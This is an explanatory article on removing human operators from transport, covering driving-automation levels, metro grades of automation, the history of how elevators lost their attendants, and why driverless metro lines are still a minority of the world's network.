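# Removing the human operator from safety-critical transport: how automation has been adopted step by step and across generations

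## What does it mean to take a human out of the control loop?

Transport automation shifts the work of running a vehicle from people to machines. Elevators, metro trains, airliners, cars and trucks have all been automated to different degrees. Most elevators run with no attendant. Some metro lines have no staff on board, while others keep a driver in the cab. Airliners fly for hours on autopilot with two pilots at the controls. A few cities have taxis with no one in the driver's seat, but people still drive nearly all other cars and trucks.

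Each of these machines has, or once had, an operator who is responsible for running it, such as an elevator attendant, train driver, pilot or motorist. Removing the operator happens in stages, because an operator does several jobs at once and machines take them over a few at a time. Even when no operator is left on board, somebody in an office still does some of these jobs.

### The control loop

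Suppose a metro train has a target speed of 60 km/h between two stations. A driver or a computer has to measure the speed, compare it with the target, apply power or brakes to close the gap, and then measure again. This repeating cycle of sensing, deciding and acting is the control loop, and it is the same whether a driver does it by eye and hand or a computer does it with a speed sensor. *Railway applications* (2025), the current standard for running urban railways from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), gives speed-keeping as an example of control. Its other example, which matters more for safety, is applying the emergency brake if the speed goes over a set limit.

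Those two loops are the easy ones. The driver also looks down the track for a person or a fallen object, checks the doors, and has to act if a passenger reports smoke. Each of these tasks is a separate loop, with different things to sense and different responses.

Driving a car divides up in a similar way. In *J3016* (2021), SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, describes nested loops. The innermost loop is steering and speed. The next is noticing other road users, responding to them and planning manoeuvres. Choosing where and when to travel lies outside both, and SAE International does not count it as part of driving, so somebody still has to tell even a fully automated car where to go.

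### In the loop, over it, outside it

A motorist with both hands on the wheel is in the loop. If she stops acting, the car soon leaves its lane.

A person can also watch over the loop, which is called supervised operation. The machine does the work while an assigned person watches continuously and must step in if it fails. A test car with a safety driver (an employee who watches the automation and can take over) is supervised however well the software drives. Liu and Xu (2025) write in *Human-controllable AI* that automation generally turns direct operators into supervisors rather than replacing them. That description fits the cockpit well but fits the elevator badly, since nobody rides along to supervise an elevator.

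Taking a human out of the control loop means that nobody has the job of watching the machine continuously. In this unsupervised operation, the machine must reach a safe state by itself, though people may help on request.

Some automated cars need a user who is between monitoring and being out of the control loop. The user may look away from the road but must respond to the car's alerts. SAE International describes this user as receptive rather than monitoring, and gives the example of a fire alarm. A person who notices one going off was not necessarily monitoring it beforehand.

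The design of the system determines which of these positions a person holds, whatever the person actually does. ISO and SAE International make this explicit in *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint edition of the same road standard, with the example of a motorist using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. If he stops watching the road, he still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. So a car whose motorist has dozed off still counts as a case of supervised operation, though a badly performed one.

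### Fallback and operational domain

The fallback is the person or system that brings the vehicle to safety when the normal controller fails. SAE International treats bringing the vehicle to safety as a separate ability from driving, which is probably the most useful idea in its standard. A system can drive an entire motorway journey competently and still be unable to cope with losing one of its radars.

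For a car, coping usually means reaching what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. In one of its examples, an automated car has a failure in a city centre and performs the fallback itself, switching on its hazard lights, pulling onto the shoulder, parking and summoning help. In another, the fallback is the person in the driver's seat. When a radar fails, the system prompts that person to take over, then slows down and keeps driving for several seconds while they do so.

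Some cars that rely on a human fallback can also pull over by themselves when the shoulder is free. SAE International does not assign them a higher level of automation for this, because a car that can manage the stop in some circumstances may not manage it in all of them. *Driving Automation Definitions*, a plain-language guide to the same levels, distinguishes trips on which the person on board may have to drive to keep the car safe from trips on which she may have to drive only to reach her destination. If she ignores the prompt to drive on the second kind of trip, the car parks somewhere other than her destination.

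Stopping a train removes the risk of a collision ahead, but passengers in a smoky tunnel are still in danger. IEC's *Railway applications* (2014), the previous edition of the railway standard, therefore has a separate term, "safe places", for stations and refuges along the line where passengers can get off with the least risk.

All of this holds only within an operational domain, which is the set of places, speeds, weather and times in which an automated system may run. SAE International calls it the operational design domain. It can be very narrow. In one of SAE's examples, a vehicle runs only on a particular military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. A claim that a machine "can drive itself" therefore means little without a stated domain. The vehicle on the base might need no human fallback, yet its software could be much less capable than that of a supervised car that goes anywhere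 on the motorway network.

### The two scales side by side

Railway engineers describe a metro line by its grade of automation (GoA), which the IEC defines by how staff and system share responsibility for the basic functions of running a train. For road vehicles, SAE International assigns driving automation levels from 0 to 5 to individual features. A single car can therefore have a Level 1 cruise control and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature, and its level at any moment depends on which feature is in use. The table matches the two scales by number and uses "system" to mean the automation.

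| Number | Rail: who drives | Rail: who watches the track | Rail: fallback | Road: who drives | Road: who watches the road | Road: fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver; system checks speed and signals | Driver | Driver | Driver and system: one of them steers, the other controls speed | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | System | Driver in the cab | Driver | System steers and controls speed | Driver | Driver |
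| 3 | System | System | Attendant aboard | System | System | User who must respond to an alert |
| 4 | System | System | System, control-centre staff, or both | System | System | System, within its operational domain |
| 5 | No such grade | – | – | System | System | System, wherever a human driver could manage |

The same number on the rail and car automation scales does not always mean the same division of work between human and machine. At GoA1, the driver still commands all acceleration and braking, and the machine only monitors him. A car with automatic emergency braking is in much the same position, but SAE International puts it at Level 0 because a momentary intervention does not count as driving.

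At number 3, the two scales give the human different roles. A GoA3 train has nobody in the front cab watching the track. Its attendant may be anywhere on board, and handles the doors and anything that goes wrong. A Level 3 motorist has to stay in the driver's seat and may have only seconds to take over a moving car. The train's attendant can respond more slowly because the train can usually brake and wait on its own track. IEC's standard covers only railways on a guideway separate from road and pedestrian traffic, which also explains why it has no grade 5, since a metro train never has to drive anywhere else.

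Neither scale measures safety. SAE International calls its levels descriptive and technical, not legal. Shneiderman also objects in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a single scale implies people must lose control whenever machines do more. The usual test for safety is an equivalent level of safety, meaning that whoever introduces a new way of operating must show that it is at least as safe as the one it replaces. The result can depend on the comparison chosen, because a new driverless line could be safer than the average metro but more dangerous than the well-run line it replaced. IEC leaves each transport authority to apply its own principles on acceptable risk and analyse the hazards of its own line, rather than setting a numerical limit.

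### One metro driver's duties, grade by grade

The 2014 edition divides running a train into twelve functions and assigns each function to staff or to the system at each grade. IEC's list of the main 2025 revisions includes no change to the grades. The table below shows only the functions that a passenger would recognise as the driver's job.

| Duty | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
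| Keeping to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, with partial checks by the system | System | System | System |
| Accelerating and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Avoiding people and objects on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Controlling the doors | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Making sure the train can start safely | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
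| Checking the condition of the train | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Handling fire, derailment and evacuation | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff, or both |

At GoA1 the driver closes the doors, checks that nobody is caught in them, starts the train, obeys the signals and brakes for the next platform, while the system supervises the train's speed. At GoA2 the driver is still responsible for the doors and for a safe departure, but the system then accelerates, holds the speed and stops the train. The driver's main task between stations is to watch the line and stop the train if something is on it. At GoA3 no driver watches the line, so it needs another way to keep people and objects off the track or to detect them. An attendant on board is still responsible for a safe departure. At GoA4 the train can run without any staff on board.

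"Staff" in the table means that people are responsible for a task, though a machine may physically do it. At GoA2, for example, the doors may open and close automatically. The table seems to conflict with a simpler one in the *World Report on Metro Automation 2018* (2019) from UITP, the international association of public transport, which has GoA2 trains setting off automatically. The two are consistent because the system starts the motors, but a person is responsible for judging that it is safe to leave.

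If smoke fills a carriage or the train breaks down between stations, somebody on board has the duty to deal with it at every grade up to GoA3. At GoA4, the system or staff in the operations control centre detect the fire, and between them they answer passengers' calls and manage the evacuation. UITP's table calls this "automatic", which oversimplifies it. IEC also lists rescue staff among the people a railway needs, and GoA4 does not remove that need, because the grade describes only who has to be on the train, not everyone who has to be available.

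Of the twelve functions, the system must perform two at GoA1, four at GoA2 and six at GoA3. GoA4 adds the other six at once, the last of them shared with the control centre. So a train can run without a driver while staff on board still perform half of the listed functions, and most of those six concern passengers and breakdowns rather than driving.

### Five ways to automate only part of the work

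Partial adoption means using automation for some tasks, places, hours or vehicles while people keep the rest. The grades and levels of automation describe only the division by task. Examples of this division are a GoA2 driver who no longer operates the brakes in normal running but still watches the track, and a motorist using adaptive cruise control.

The work can also be divided between human and machine by place. IEC allows for a line with equipment on only part of its length, and calls the stretch where trains pass between the equipped and unequipped parts a "transfer track". Many road features also work only in certain places. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature drives on a congested motorway, but a person drives to and from the motorway, so that person still has to be in the car even if the automation is excellent.

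Adoption can also depend on the time of day. SAE International describes an automated truck that carries parts along fixed roads from a seaport to a distribution centre 30 miles away, but only in the daytime. After dark the owner has to put a driver in it or leave it parked. The truck is limited by both hour and route, and real services may well combine more kinds of limit.

A fleet can also be mixed, with automation on only some of its vehicles. IEC's 2025 edition has terms for trains without the equipment and for trains whose equipment has stopped working. Because only equipped trains report their own position, a line that carries both kinds needs another way to locate the unequipped trains, such as detectors beside the track.

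In the fifth kind, the operator does her work from outside the vehicle. This is easy to mistake for full automation because no operator is on board. On a metro she may sit in the operations control centre. On the road she may give remote assistance, which means answering a vehicle's requests for help or suggesting a path without steering it moment by moment. In SAE International's examples, the software does all the driving. A car stops at unexpected roadworks, and a person in an office draws it a new path around them. Another stops for an object in its lane, and the assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the car to carry on.

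In remote driving, a person at a distance steers and brakes in real time, and SAE International does not regard this as automation. Its definitions also allow a Level 3 vehicle to have nobody in the driver's seat if a remote person is ready to act as the fallback. An empty seat is therefore poor evidence of whether the human has left the loop or how much labour the owner has saved. One remote assistant can look after several cars if they seldom need help, but a remote driver can handle only one at a time.

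## Why did elevators keep their operators for decades after they could run without them?

Some people had push-button elevators in their houses by about 1900 and ran the cars themselves, but office towers kept an attendant in each car until the 1950s. The usual explanation is that riders were afraid to travel without one. Henn's National Public Radio story, *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, describes a driverless elevator that arrived in 1900 and that riders hated. In Henn's account, operators kept their jobs until 1945, when they went on strike in New York and building owners demanded a change.

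Miller (2026) used to give this account when writing about automated vehicles, but he rejects it in *The 25-Year Elevator Gap*. He counts 25 years from the first elevator that could run itself to the first office tower whose elevators ran without operators, and he argues that several ordinary forces, rather than a strike, ended the delay. Henn's gap is twice as long because he starts from a slow car that carried one party at a time. Miller's figure fits the machines of 1925, which could answer calls from a whole building.

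### Push buttons at home

Elevator operators had two main tasks, moving the car and working the doors, which engineers automated separately, according to Elevator World's *Elevator Door Operators*. Private houses did not employ operators. In 1884 Cyrus Baldwin patented a house elevator that a resident could start from any landing by pulling a rope beside the door. A clamp gripped the control rope while the shaft door was open, so the car could not move, according to Elevator World's *A History of Elevator Doors*. The first push buttons therefore replaced the rope in elevators that already had no operator.

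In Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, architectural historian Lee Gray traces push-button elevator controls through their patents. In John Clark's 1886 design, the rider had to hold the button down until the car reached the right floor. In Andrew Coyle's 1891 design, the rider pressed a numbered button once and the car stopped at that floor by itself. But a switch under the car's floor disabled the landing buttons while anyone was aboard, so the car could serve only one passenger or one group at a time.

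The Otis Elevator Company sold a push-button house elevator from 1898. A drum geared to the motor tracked the car's position, slowed the car before the chosen floor and stopped it there. An open door anywhere in the shaft broke the circuit. Otis told buyers that the device was "so simple a child can operate the car with entire safety", according to Elevator World.

The Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, investigated this elevator in 1902 and recommended its inventors for a medal. Its committee reasoned that a designer can leave a great deal to an attendant's discretion, but has to foresee every combination of events if the riders are unskilled and nobody is nearby to correct their mistakes. The committee visited a working machine and tried every combination its members could think of. This is the fallback problem again, but it was fairly easy to solve here because an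 elevator can usually stop in its own shaft without getting in anyone's way.

Passengers still had plenty to do. Gray lists eight steps: call the car, open the shaft and car doors, get in, close the doors, press a floor button, open the doors on arrival, get out, and close them again. If someone forgot the last step, nobody else could use the car, because it would not move with a door open. In 1895 the engineer Cyprien Mailloux patented an alarm that a waiting passenger could set off at the landing where the car was standing open. A family could put up with such inconvenience, but a few hundred office workers arriving at nine in the morning probably could not.

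### Levelling, and calls from a whole building

Push-button cars also had to be slow, because at higher speeds they did not stop level with the floor. In tall buildings an operator judged the stop by eye. Micro-levelling solved this problem in the early 1920s. In Otis's version, the main motor cut out as the car approached a landing and a second motor brought it level. The operator still decided where to stop, worked the doors and started the car.

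Otis followed this in 1924 with signal control, which left the operator only to press buttons and open the doors. *Otis Elevator Company*, a history of the firm, says the change was made because operators could not read blurred floor numbers or answer flashing signals above a certain speed. The new cars could stop accurately from twice the speed that manual operation allowed, which made taller buildings worth constructing. In tall buildings, then, speed first justified the cost of automation, and owners could have it without dismissing their operators.

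In 1925 three Otis engineers, David Lindquist, Edward Dunn and David Larson, applied for patents on three kinds of automatic elevator within four months. Elevator World sets out what each one left to a person:

- In the February design, an operator pressed the floor buttons, opened and closed the doors, and started the car. The car stopped by itself for people waiting on the landings.
- The first of two designs filed in May was for department stores. The car stopped at every floor, and the operator worked the doors, started the car and announced the merchandise.
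- The other May design had no operator. Passengers pressed the buttons and closed the car door behind them.

The operatorless design used what Otis called collective control. Suppose a passenger is going down from the eighth floor, and people on the fifth and third floors have pressed their "down" buttons. The car stops at both floors and takes everyone to the ground floor together. A house elevator would not have answered those calls until the first passenger got out. Several cars could also work together. One car handled light traffic, others started up as calls accumulated, and only one car stopped for each call.

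This was all or most of the technology an office tower needed. Yet the February design had a panel full of operator controls, including an emergency switch behind glass for running the car with its doors open in a fire, a half-speed switch and a switch for skipping floors when the car was full. Gray takes this as a sign that the inventors were reluctant to remove the operator from large buildings with fast elevators. Owners generally did not install the passenger-operated version in busy buildings.

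### Dual control

Some owners of busy buildings chose a compromise known as dual control, which Gray calls a stopgap. A changeover switch gave the elevator two modes. During the morning, noon and evening rush hours, an operator drove the car by hand, while an indicator in the car showed where to stop and which way waiting passengers wanted to go. At quiet times passengers ran the car themselves with push buttons, so the owner needed only one part-time operator.

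Dual control is an early case of partial adoption by time of day. As with SAE International's truck that drives itself only in daylight, a person took the harder hours, which for the elevator were the busier ones rather than the more dangerous ones. A simple push-button car answered one call at a time, while an operator could fill the car and stop wherever people wanted to get out. Collective control removed much of that advantage, but passengers still had to close the doors.

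### Why the doors took so long

In the mid-1920s, manufacturers fitted powered doors to elevators with operators, but passenger-operated cars kept manual doors. The powered doors started to open automatically in the last few inches before the landing, and the operator closed them with a lever. Gray found no explanation from the time for this difference, but suggests that powered doors were too crude to be safe without an operator.

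In the Empire State Building, which opened in 1931, elevator attendants still did only a little of the work. Popular Science described an imaginary ride in one of the building's 58 "electrical robots". Passengers called out their floors, and the attendant pressed a button for each one and moved a lever to start the doors closing. The car then accelerated, stopped, levelled and opened its doors automatically. It also stopped for people on the landings without the attendant knowing of the call beforehand. If the car was full, he threw a switch that passed calls on to the next one. His job was close to that of a GoA2 train driver, who is still in charge of the doors.

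The doors were more than a formality, since a powered door can hit someone. In a patent of 1952, two Otis engineers, William Bruns and Samuel Davis, wrote that the attendant who starts the car "also acts as a guard" against closing doors. Removing him required a substitute for that duty, and Elevator World's *Door Reversal Devices* describes several that manufacturers tried:

- Westinghouse advertised a light beam across the doorway from 1932. A passenger who interrupted it kept the doors open, or made closing doors reverse.
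- A rubber edge, which Cyrus Bassett adapted from subway cars in a patent application of 1937, reversed the door on contact. The passenger still got a knock.
- Otis's system of the early 1950s surrounded the door edges with an electrostatic field and reversed the doors when a body came within about four inches.
- Pressure mats, which installers were laying in front of elevators by 1956, delayed the closing until everyone had stepped off the mat.

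Door safety also affected how many people an elevator could move in a given time. The Empire State Building's planners expected about 15,000 people to go down between 5 and 5:30 p.m., or roughly 260 for each of the 58 cars. That left little time for doors to close slowly for safety. In 1957 the maker of one pressure mat advertised a closing cycle of three seconds instead of the usual 12, which would save a minute and a half on a trip with ten stops. This was a sales claim, but the whole industry sold doors on speed. Otis (1960) was still telling customers in Hong Kong that seconds saved at each stop could add up to hours of faster service in a busy building.

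Slow elevator service was expensive for building owners. Time reported that office tenants fretted after waiting 30 seconds. It put the cost of extra elevators at the Empire State Building at nearly $400,000, plus more than four acres of rentable floor space. An owner who saved on operators' wages but needed more shafts to carry the same number of people could easily have lost money.

### The operatorless office building of 1950

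Even people inside the industry doubted that a busy office could do without elevator operators. Joshua Shirley, an Otis construction supervisor who had installed elevators for 35 years, assumed it could not when he applied for a patent in May 1950. Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design* describes his plan to put a television camera and a two-way speaker in each car, so that operators at a console could ask passengers where they were going and press the buttons for them. He wanted to free the space an attendant took up in the car for another passenger. His idea resembles the remote operation that companies now use on some roads.

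In 1950, Otis installed elevators without operators in the Atlantic Refining Building in Dallas. *The Evolution of Elevators*, by Nichols, who works for Otis, calls this the first operatorless elevator and dates automatic doors to 1948. It can't literally have been the first, because Otis had already sold elevators without operators for half a century. The Southeastern Architectural Archive (2011) more accurately describes the Dallas building as the first new office building with self-service elevators. The California Company Building in New Orleans followed a few months later. Its elevators reduced the need for staff and were coordinated, so that when one car left the first floor, another started down from the top.

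The New Orleans building also began a boom in office construction after about twenty years in which the city had built very little. If other American cities were similar, the lack of new buildings explains part of the delay. Collective control went on sale in the mid-1920s, and only a few years later the Depression and then the war meant there were few new towers to install it in.

The new systems did not immediately replace every judgment an operator had made. An operator with a full car could ignore further calls, but an automatic car needed some way to detect that it was full. Charles Lerch, an elevator engineer in Chicago, thought weighing the passengers was unreliable because people's weights vary widely. In 1953 he applied for a patent on a floor of sprung panels that measured how much of the car's area people were standing on. He also designed a sign that flashed "OUT" on the landing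 to warn those waiting that others were about to get off. Some door systems of the 1950s lit a lamp on a dispatcher's panel if something blocked a doorway for too long, so someone in the building could still help even though no attendant rode in the car.

### How much did fear matter?

Some riders were uneasy. Gray told Henn about people who walked into a car, saw no operator and walked straight out. The installer who promoted pressure mats in 1956 wrote that even doors that reversed without touching anyone could scare people unused to elevators.

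But fear does not explain the timing well. In Henn's account, the industry won riders over after 1945 with advertisements showing children and grandmothers, a red stop button, an emergency telephone and a recorded voice that told people what to do. Most of these reassurances were much older than the strike. Mailloux's 1895 design had a stop button, as did the Otis house elevator, whose brochure from about 1901 showed a small girl on tiptoe reaching for the button. In 1931 every car in the Empire State Building had both a telephone and an attendant. Only the recorded voice may have been new, and in 1957 one manufacturer was offering a pressure mat that could trigger tape-recorded instructions.

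People also rode without operators in apartment houses throughout the years when offices kept theirs, and many of them presumably commuted to those offices. If fear had been the main obstacle, apartment houses should have kept their operators too. Riders may have been more nervous in tall buildings full of strangers, but nobody seems to have surveyed them at the time.

Another fear, of crime, became important once the operators began to leave. In 1953 the Chicago operators' union, which had 4,000 members, appealed to tenants. Pessimists Archive's *Chicago Union Opens Drive Against Automatic Elevators* (1953) reproduces a report in which the union's president, Martin Dwyer, argued that operators could have prevented assaults, robberies and murders in apartment houses. He added that operators had some police powers and that rents would not fall when they left.

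Dwyer had an obvious interest in saying so, but riders in New York had the same worry ten years later. Realtime1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a retelling of a news report from that November, describes young women who refused to board an empty car and waited until half a dozen people were inside. The police had no figures indicating that crime had risen since automatic elevators became popular, but some newer buildings had put television cameras in the cars, with a doorman watching the screens in the lobby. Automatic elevators could not watch over passengers as operators had, so the owners of those buildings gave that job to the doorman.

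### What the 1945 strike did

Freeman (2021), in *Working Class New York*, counts 15,000 strikers in commercial buildings, including doormen, porters and maintenance workers as well as elevator operators. The strike began on 24 September 1945, and for a week more than 1.5 million people stayed home or milled around in the streets. Freeman gives an estimate that it cost the economy $100 million, which Henn wrongly describes as lost taxes. Federal tax collections fell by $8 million a day. After five days Governor Thomas Dewey pressed both sides to accept an arbitrator, who imposed terms favourable to the strikers.

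Automatic elevators would not have kept all of those people at work. A quarter of a million garment workers stayed out because they would not cross a picket line, and porters and maintenance workers could have picketed a building without elevator operators. Parziale (2021) also studies the strike as solidarity between trades. The employers' response he traces was a change in the law, the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted sympathy strikes.

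In March 1936 a strike left many New York buildings without elevators for 15 days, according to Time, about twice as long as in 1945. More than 10,000 strikers then went back to work in 2,500 buildings, according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *New York Strike Ends* (1936). During a 1943 walkout at Radio City, only two of the RCA Building's 40 elevators were running, according to Papers Past's *Liftmen Strike*. Neither strike eliminated the operator's job. The first operatorless office building opened in Dallas five years after the 1945 strike, and New York still had 35,000 operators in 1950. The 1945 strike may well have made owners keener to buy automatic elevators, particularly since they lost it, but it cannot have made those elevators practical.

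### Wages and the Empire State Building

The argument for removing operators to save wages was also old. In 1927 J. G. Morgan of Otis told a convention of building managers that two apartment-house elevators running day and night needed four operators, who cost about $4,000 a year in total. Apartment houses had to pay operators to work through the night for a handful of passengers. Their traffic was light enough for passengers to run the cars themselves, so they could save these wages decades before towers could.

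By the 1960s the sums worked for the tallest building in the world. In 1963 the Empire State Building employed 100 operators for its 74 elevators. Its managers planned to have 58 automatic cars running by the end of 1965, at a cost of $2 million, and to dismiss 65 operators. They expected to recover the money within five years. The saving this implies is

$$\frac{\$2{,}000{,}000}{65 \times 5} \approx \$6{,}150 \text{ per job per year.}$$

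This is the smallest saving that would pay back the cost in five years, if the jobs were the only saving and interest is ignored. It includes everything the building spent on an operator, so the operator's pay may have been lower. Morgan's 1927 figure works out to $1,000 per operator. The sixfold difference suggests that the saving from removing an operator had grown considerably, although the two jobs were not identical and a dollar bought less in 1963.

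Even under the plan, 35 operators would have stayed and 16 cars would have gone without the new equipment. The plan also came more than thirty years after the building opened with elevators that needed an attendant for little besides buttons and doors. Owners do not scrap working elevators just because a better kind exists, so the change was spread over many years. Elevator World's *1963* describes the conversion of older machines as a continuing problem for the industry that year, with at least nine competing control systems to choose from. When the astronaut Gordon Cooper visited the US Capitol in May 1963, soon after circling the Earth 22 times, an 18-year-old student operated the elevator reserved for him using manual controls.

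New York City as a whole had 35,000 operators in 1950 and 10,000 in 1963, according to figures from Thomas Shortman, president of the building workers' union, reported in Realtime1960s. That fall of 71%, or about 9% a year on average, was fast for an occupation but slow compared with a strike, and a building owner could spread the change over several budgets. In 1952 operators had told a Philadelphia reporter that automatic elevators were many years from replacing them, but Shortman now expected the job to disappear from New York within a decade. His union outlasted the job, and its New York branch, Local 32B, which striking elevator operators had founded in 1934, had 42,801 members in 1976, according to Reuther Library's *Local 32B Headquarters, 1954* (2008).

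### One occupation out of 271

Elevator operator is the only occupation in the 1950 US census whose disappearance Bessen (2016) could attribute largely to automation. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, he traced what had become of the census's 271 detailed occupations by 2010, individually checking those that had been renamed or merged into larger categories. Many had disappeared for other reasons, such as falling demand for boardinghouses or the obsolescence of the telegraph. Press versions such as World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* give the number of occupations as 270.

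Automation in the other occupations was nearly always partial, and partial automation can even increase employment. Bessen gives the example of nineteenth-century weaving, where machines took over 98% of the labour needed to make a yard of cloth. The number of weavers still rose, because cloth became much cheaper and people bought so much more of it. Elevator operators could not benefit in this way, because once elevators could run without them, building more elevators did not create more jobs for them.

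Bessen's classification involves some judgment. He does not count airline ticket kiosks as automation, because travellers now do work that ticket agents used to do. Elevator passengers also took over some work, pressing the floor buttons that an attendant once pressed. But machines took over the driving, the levelling and the doors, so calling the change "largely" automation seems fair.

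## Why do some metro lines run without drivers while others keep them?

A metro train, like an elevator, usually has its route to itself, and engineers could make one drive itself by the 1960s. Even so, at the end of 2023 only about a tenth of the world's metro length ran at GoA4, the grade that needs no staff on the train. Most of those lines never had drivers. Cities find it much harder to remove drivers from an existing line than to build a new one without them, because the existing line's builders assumed there would always be someone in the cab.

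### Two ways to automate a train

Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations (GoA2) since the line opened in 1968. The driver closes the doors and presses two buttons to start the train. Other Tube trains in 1968 also carried a guard to work the doors, but automation gave the Victoria line's driver time to do this, so the line did not need a guard. London kept the driver when it replaced the line's trains and signalling around 2010.

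Kobe, Japan, opened the first fully automated line in 1981, according to Rail UK, and Lille, France, followed in 1983. Both were new lines planned without drivers, with short trains and platform doors, so no driver lost a job and no station had to be rebuilt. Cities first used full automation on lines with small trains, but by 2018 three-quarters of the total length of automated lines had trains that could hold at least 300 passengers, according to UITP.

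London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, falls between lines with drivers and lines with unattended trains. Its designers made it capable of running unattended, but an attendant rides on each train. *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, classes it nominally as GoA3.

London's Docklands trains can run into an open platform at Bank station without a driver, for reasons that may not apply to other London lines. Hawkins, in *Driverless Trains on London Underground*, gives the explanation offered by Transport for London, which runs the city's public transport. The railway began as a small demonstration project and has kept "grandfather rights" to its original way of working. Its platforms are straight and level with the trains, and its ten busiest station pairs carry only 28% as many people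 as the Underground's ten busiest. As crowds have grown, the attendant has gone back to working from the control panel at the front of the train at peak times and on the more crowded stretches.

### How much of the world's metro is driverless?

Published figures for the length of GoA4 metro lines in 2023 differ. Rollingstock World gives 1,686 km, or 9% of the world's metro length, from a study by UITP and the consultancy Roland Berger. UITP's *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025) gives 2,279 km at the end of 2023, or 11%. The lower figure probably comes from older data, because UITP's yearly series gives 1,720 km for the end of 2021, when 1,686 km would have been almost exactly 9% of the network.

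The newest count is more than 2,300 km of automated metro lines, about 1,000 km of it in China, according to *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, a 2026 study by RATP Dev, a subsidiary of the Paris metro's operator.

In 2000 the world had 205 km of GoA4 line, in 13 cities. By 2023, 60 cities had at least one such line. Nearly all of this growth came from new lines. In 2019 UITP expected conversions of existing lines, all of them in Europe, to supply less than 7% of the growth over the following decade.

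Most new metro track still opens with staff on the trains. The length of unattended (GoA4) lines grew by 75%, or a little under 1,000 km, between 2020 and 2023, according to UITP. The world's metro network grew by about 3,160 km over the same period, so less than a third of the new length was driverless, even though the technology was forty years old and the builders had no old tunnels to work around.

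Driverless metros have grown more slowly than forecast. In 2019 UITP expected another 2,000 km within five years, which would have brought the total to about 3,000 km by the end of 2023. Current forecasts for 2030 range from 3,400 km, reported by Rollingstock World, to double today's length, cited by RATP Dev, and they may well be too high as well.

### What a line needs when nobody is on the train

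Britain's regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, applies the test of an equivalent level of safety. It goes through the driver's work in detail, including things drivers do without much thought, such as noticing damaged track or a storm. The table shows some of the substitutes it expects for these tasks.

| What staff on the train do | What a GoA4 line needs instead |
|---|---|
| Check the platform edge before and while leaving | Platform barriers, or sensors along the whole gap, that stop the train if something is in the way |
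| Look out for objects on the track | Detectors that look further ahead as the train goes faster, where safety requires them |
| Feel a derailment and brake | A sensor that applies the brakes and warns controllers, who stop other trains |
| Notice slippery rails | A system that detects poor grip and alerts controllers |
| Talk to passengers | A two-way voice link in every carriage, with an automatic alarm if the link itself fails |
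| See whether the line is clear after a long closure | A run over the whole line by a train without passengers, or one with a driver, after a stop of more than 24 hours |

Platform doors are the usual way to protect the track. According to UITP, 77% of stations on fully automated lines had them in 2018, and the others relied on equipment that detects a person on the track. Doors are expensive, but they keep people off the track. Detection equipment works only after someone has fallen, and the train still needs enough distance to stop.

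Small faults are also harder to deal with when there is no driver. If a bag jams a door, a driver can walk back and look at it. On an unattended train, the doors reopen and close again. If they are still blocked after a set number of attempts, the Office of Rail and Road wants an alarm raised in the control room, and the train must stay where it is until an authorised person has found and recorded the cause.

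An unattended metro line still needs staff close by in case a train stalls between stations. The train may have a "limp home" mode, but if that fails, staff have to make the track safe and evacuate the passengers. Then someone can board and drive the train from a console, a controller can drive it remotely at limited speed with a clear view ahead, or another train can fetch it. In *Safety Aspects in Unattended Train Operation (UTO)*, Senk (2024), chief technology officer of Vienna's metro operator, describes the operator's plan to keep staff constantly patrolling the line.

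### Getting people out of a tunnel

STRMTG, the French government's technical service for metros and cable cars, reports in *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025) that passengers in France have had to leave trains between stations about 40 times a year on average over the past decade, and that the number is rising. A few of these evacuations involved several thousand people. They happened on lines with drivers as well as on driverless ones, so having a driver does not prevent them.

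STRMTG expects mass evacuations to become a bigger problem as more lines go driverless. Automatic control systems are becoming more complex and often respond to a fault by stopping trains in the tunnel. New lines also have bigger trains and longer gaps between stations. With no driver on the spot, controllers can only estimate how many people have to get out, how many staff they need and how long the evacuation will take. Of STRMTG's 19 good-practice sheets, 12 are about preventing mass evacuations.

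Passengers can also decide to evacuate on their own. When someone pulls an evacuation handle, the train either continues to the next station or stops on the line, and a controller judges whether people need to get out at once, later or not at all. *Évolutions de la gestion de l'évacuation passagers*, a presentation from the train manufacturer Siemens (Kircher and Vaucher De La Croix, 2025), lists reasons for pulling the handle that range from a fire to a missed stop. Once a train is stuck in a tunnel and a passenger has pulled the handle, STRMTG treats the evacuation as irreversible. UITP has collected cases from its members in which passengers evacuated a driverless train without staff help.

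### Why conversion costs more than building from scratch

Designers of a new line can make the platforms straight, leave room for a walkway beside the track and order trains whose doors line up with the platform doors. Engineers converting an old line have to fit these features into a structure that may have no room for them. London's deep Tube lines run through narrow single-track tunnels without walkways. Barnet Post's *TfL rejects driverless trains* (2022) reports that Seb Dance, the city's deputy mayor for transport, told the London Assembly that adding walkways and emergency access points would require widening whole tunnels.

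Stations are another obstacle. Many Tube platforms are curved and their heights vary, which leaves large gaps between platform and train. A driver can watch these gaps, but a driverless train would need extra equipment to fill them. Platform doors also have to match the train. Hawkins lists several branches where two kinds of train share platforms, so platform doors would not work and drivers would have to stay. A line's route can also be an obstacle. The Elizabeth line has suitable equipment in its new tunnels, but its trains continue onto the main-line railway at both ends.

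The line also has to keep running during the work. Many metros operate for close to 20 hours a day, as RATP Dev points out, and maintenance crews already need the few hours left at night. Much of the testing has to take place on the working line, because a test site cannot fully reproduce it.

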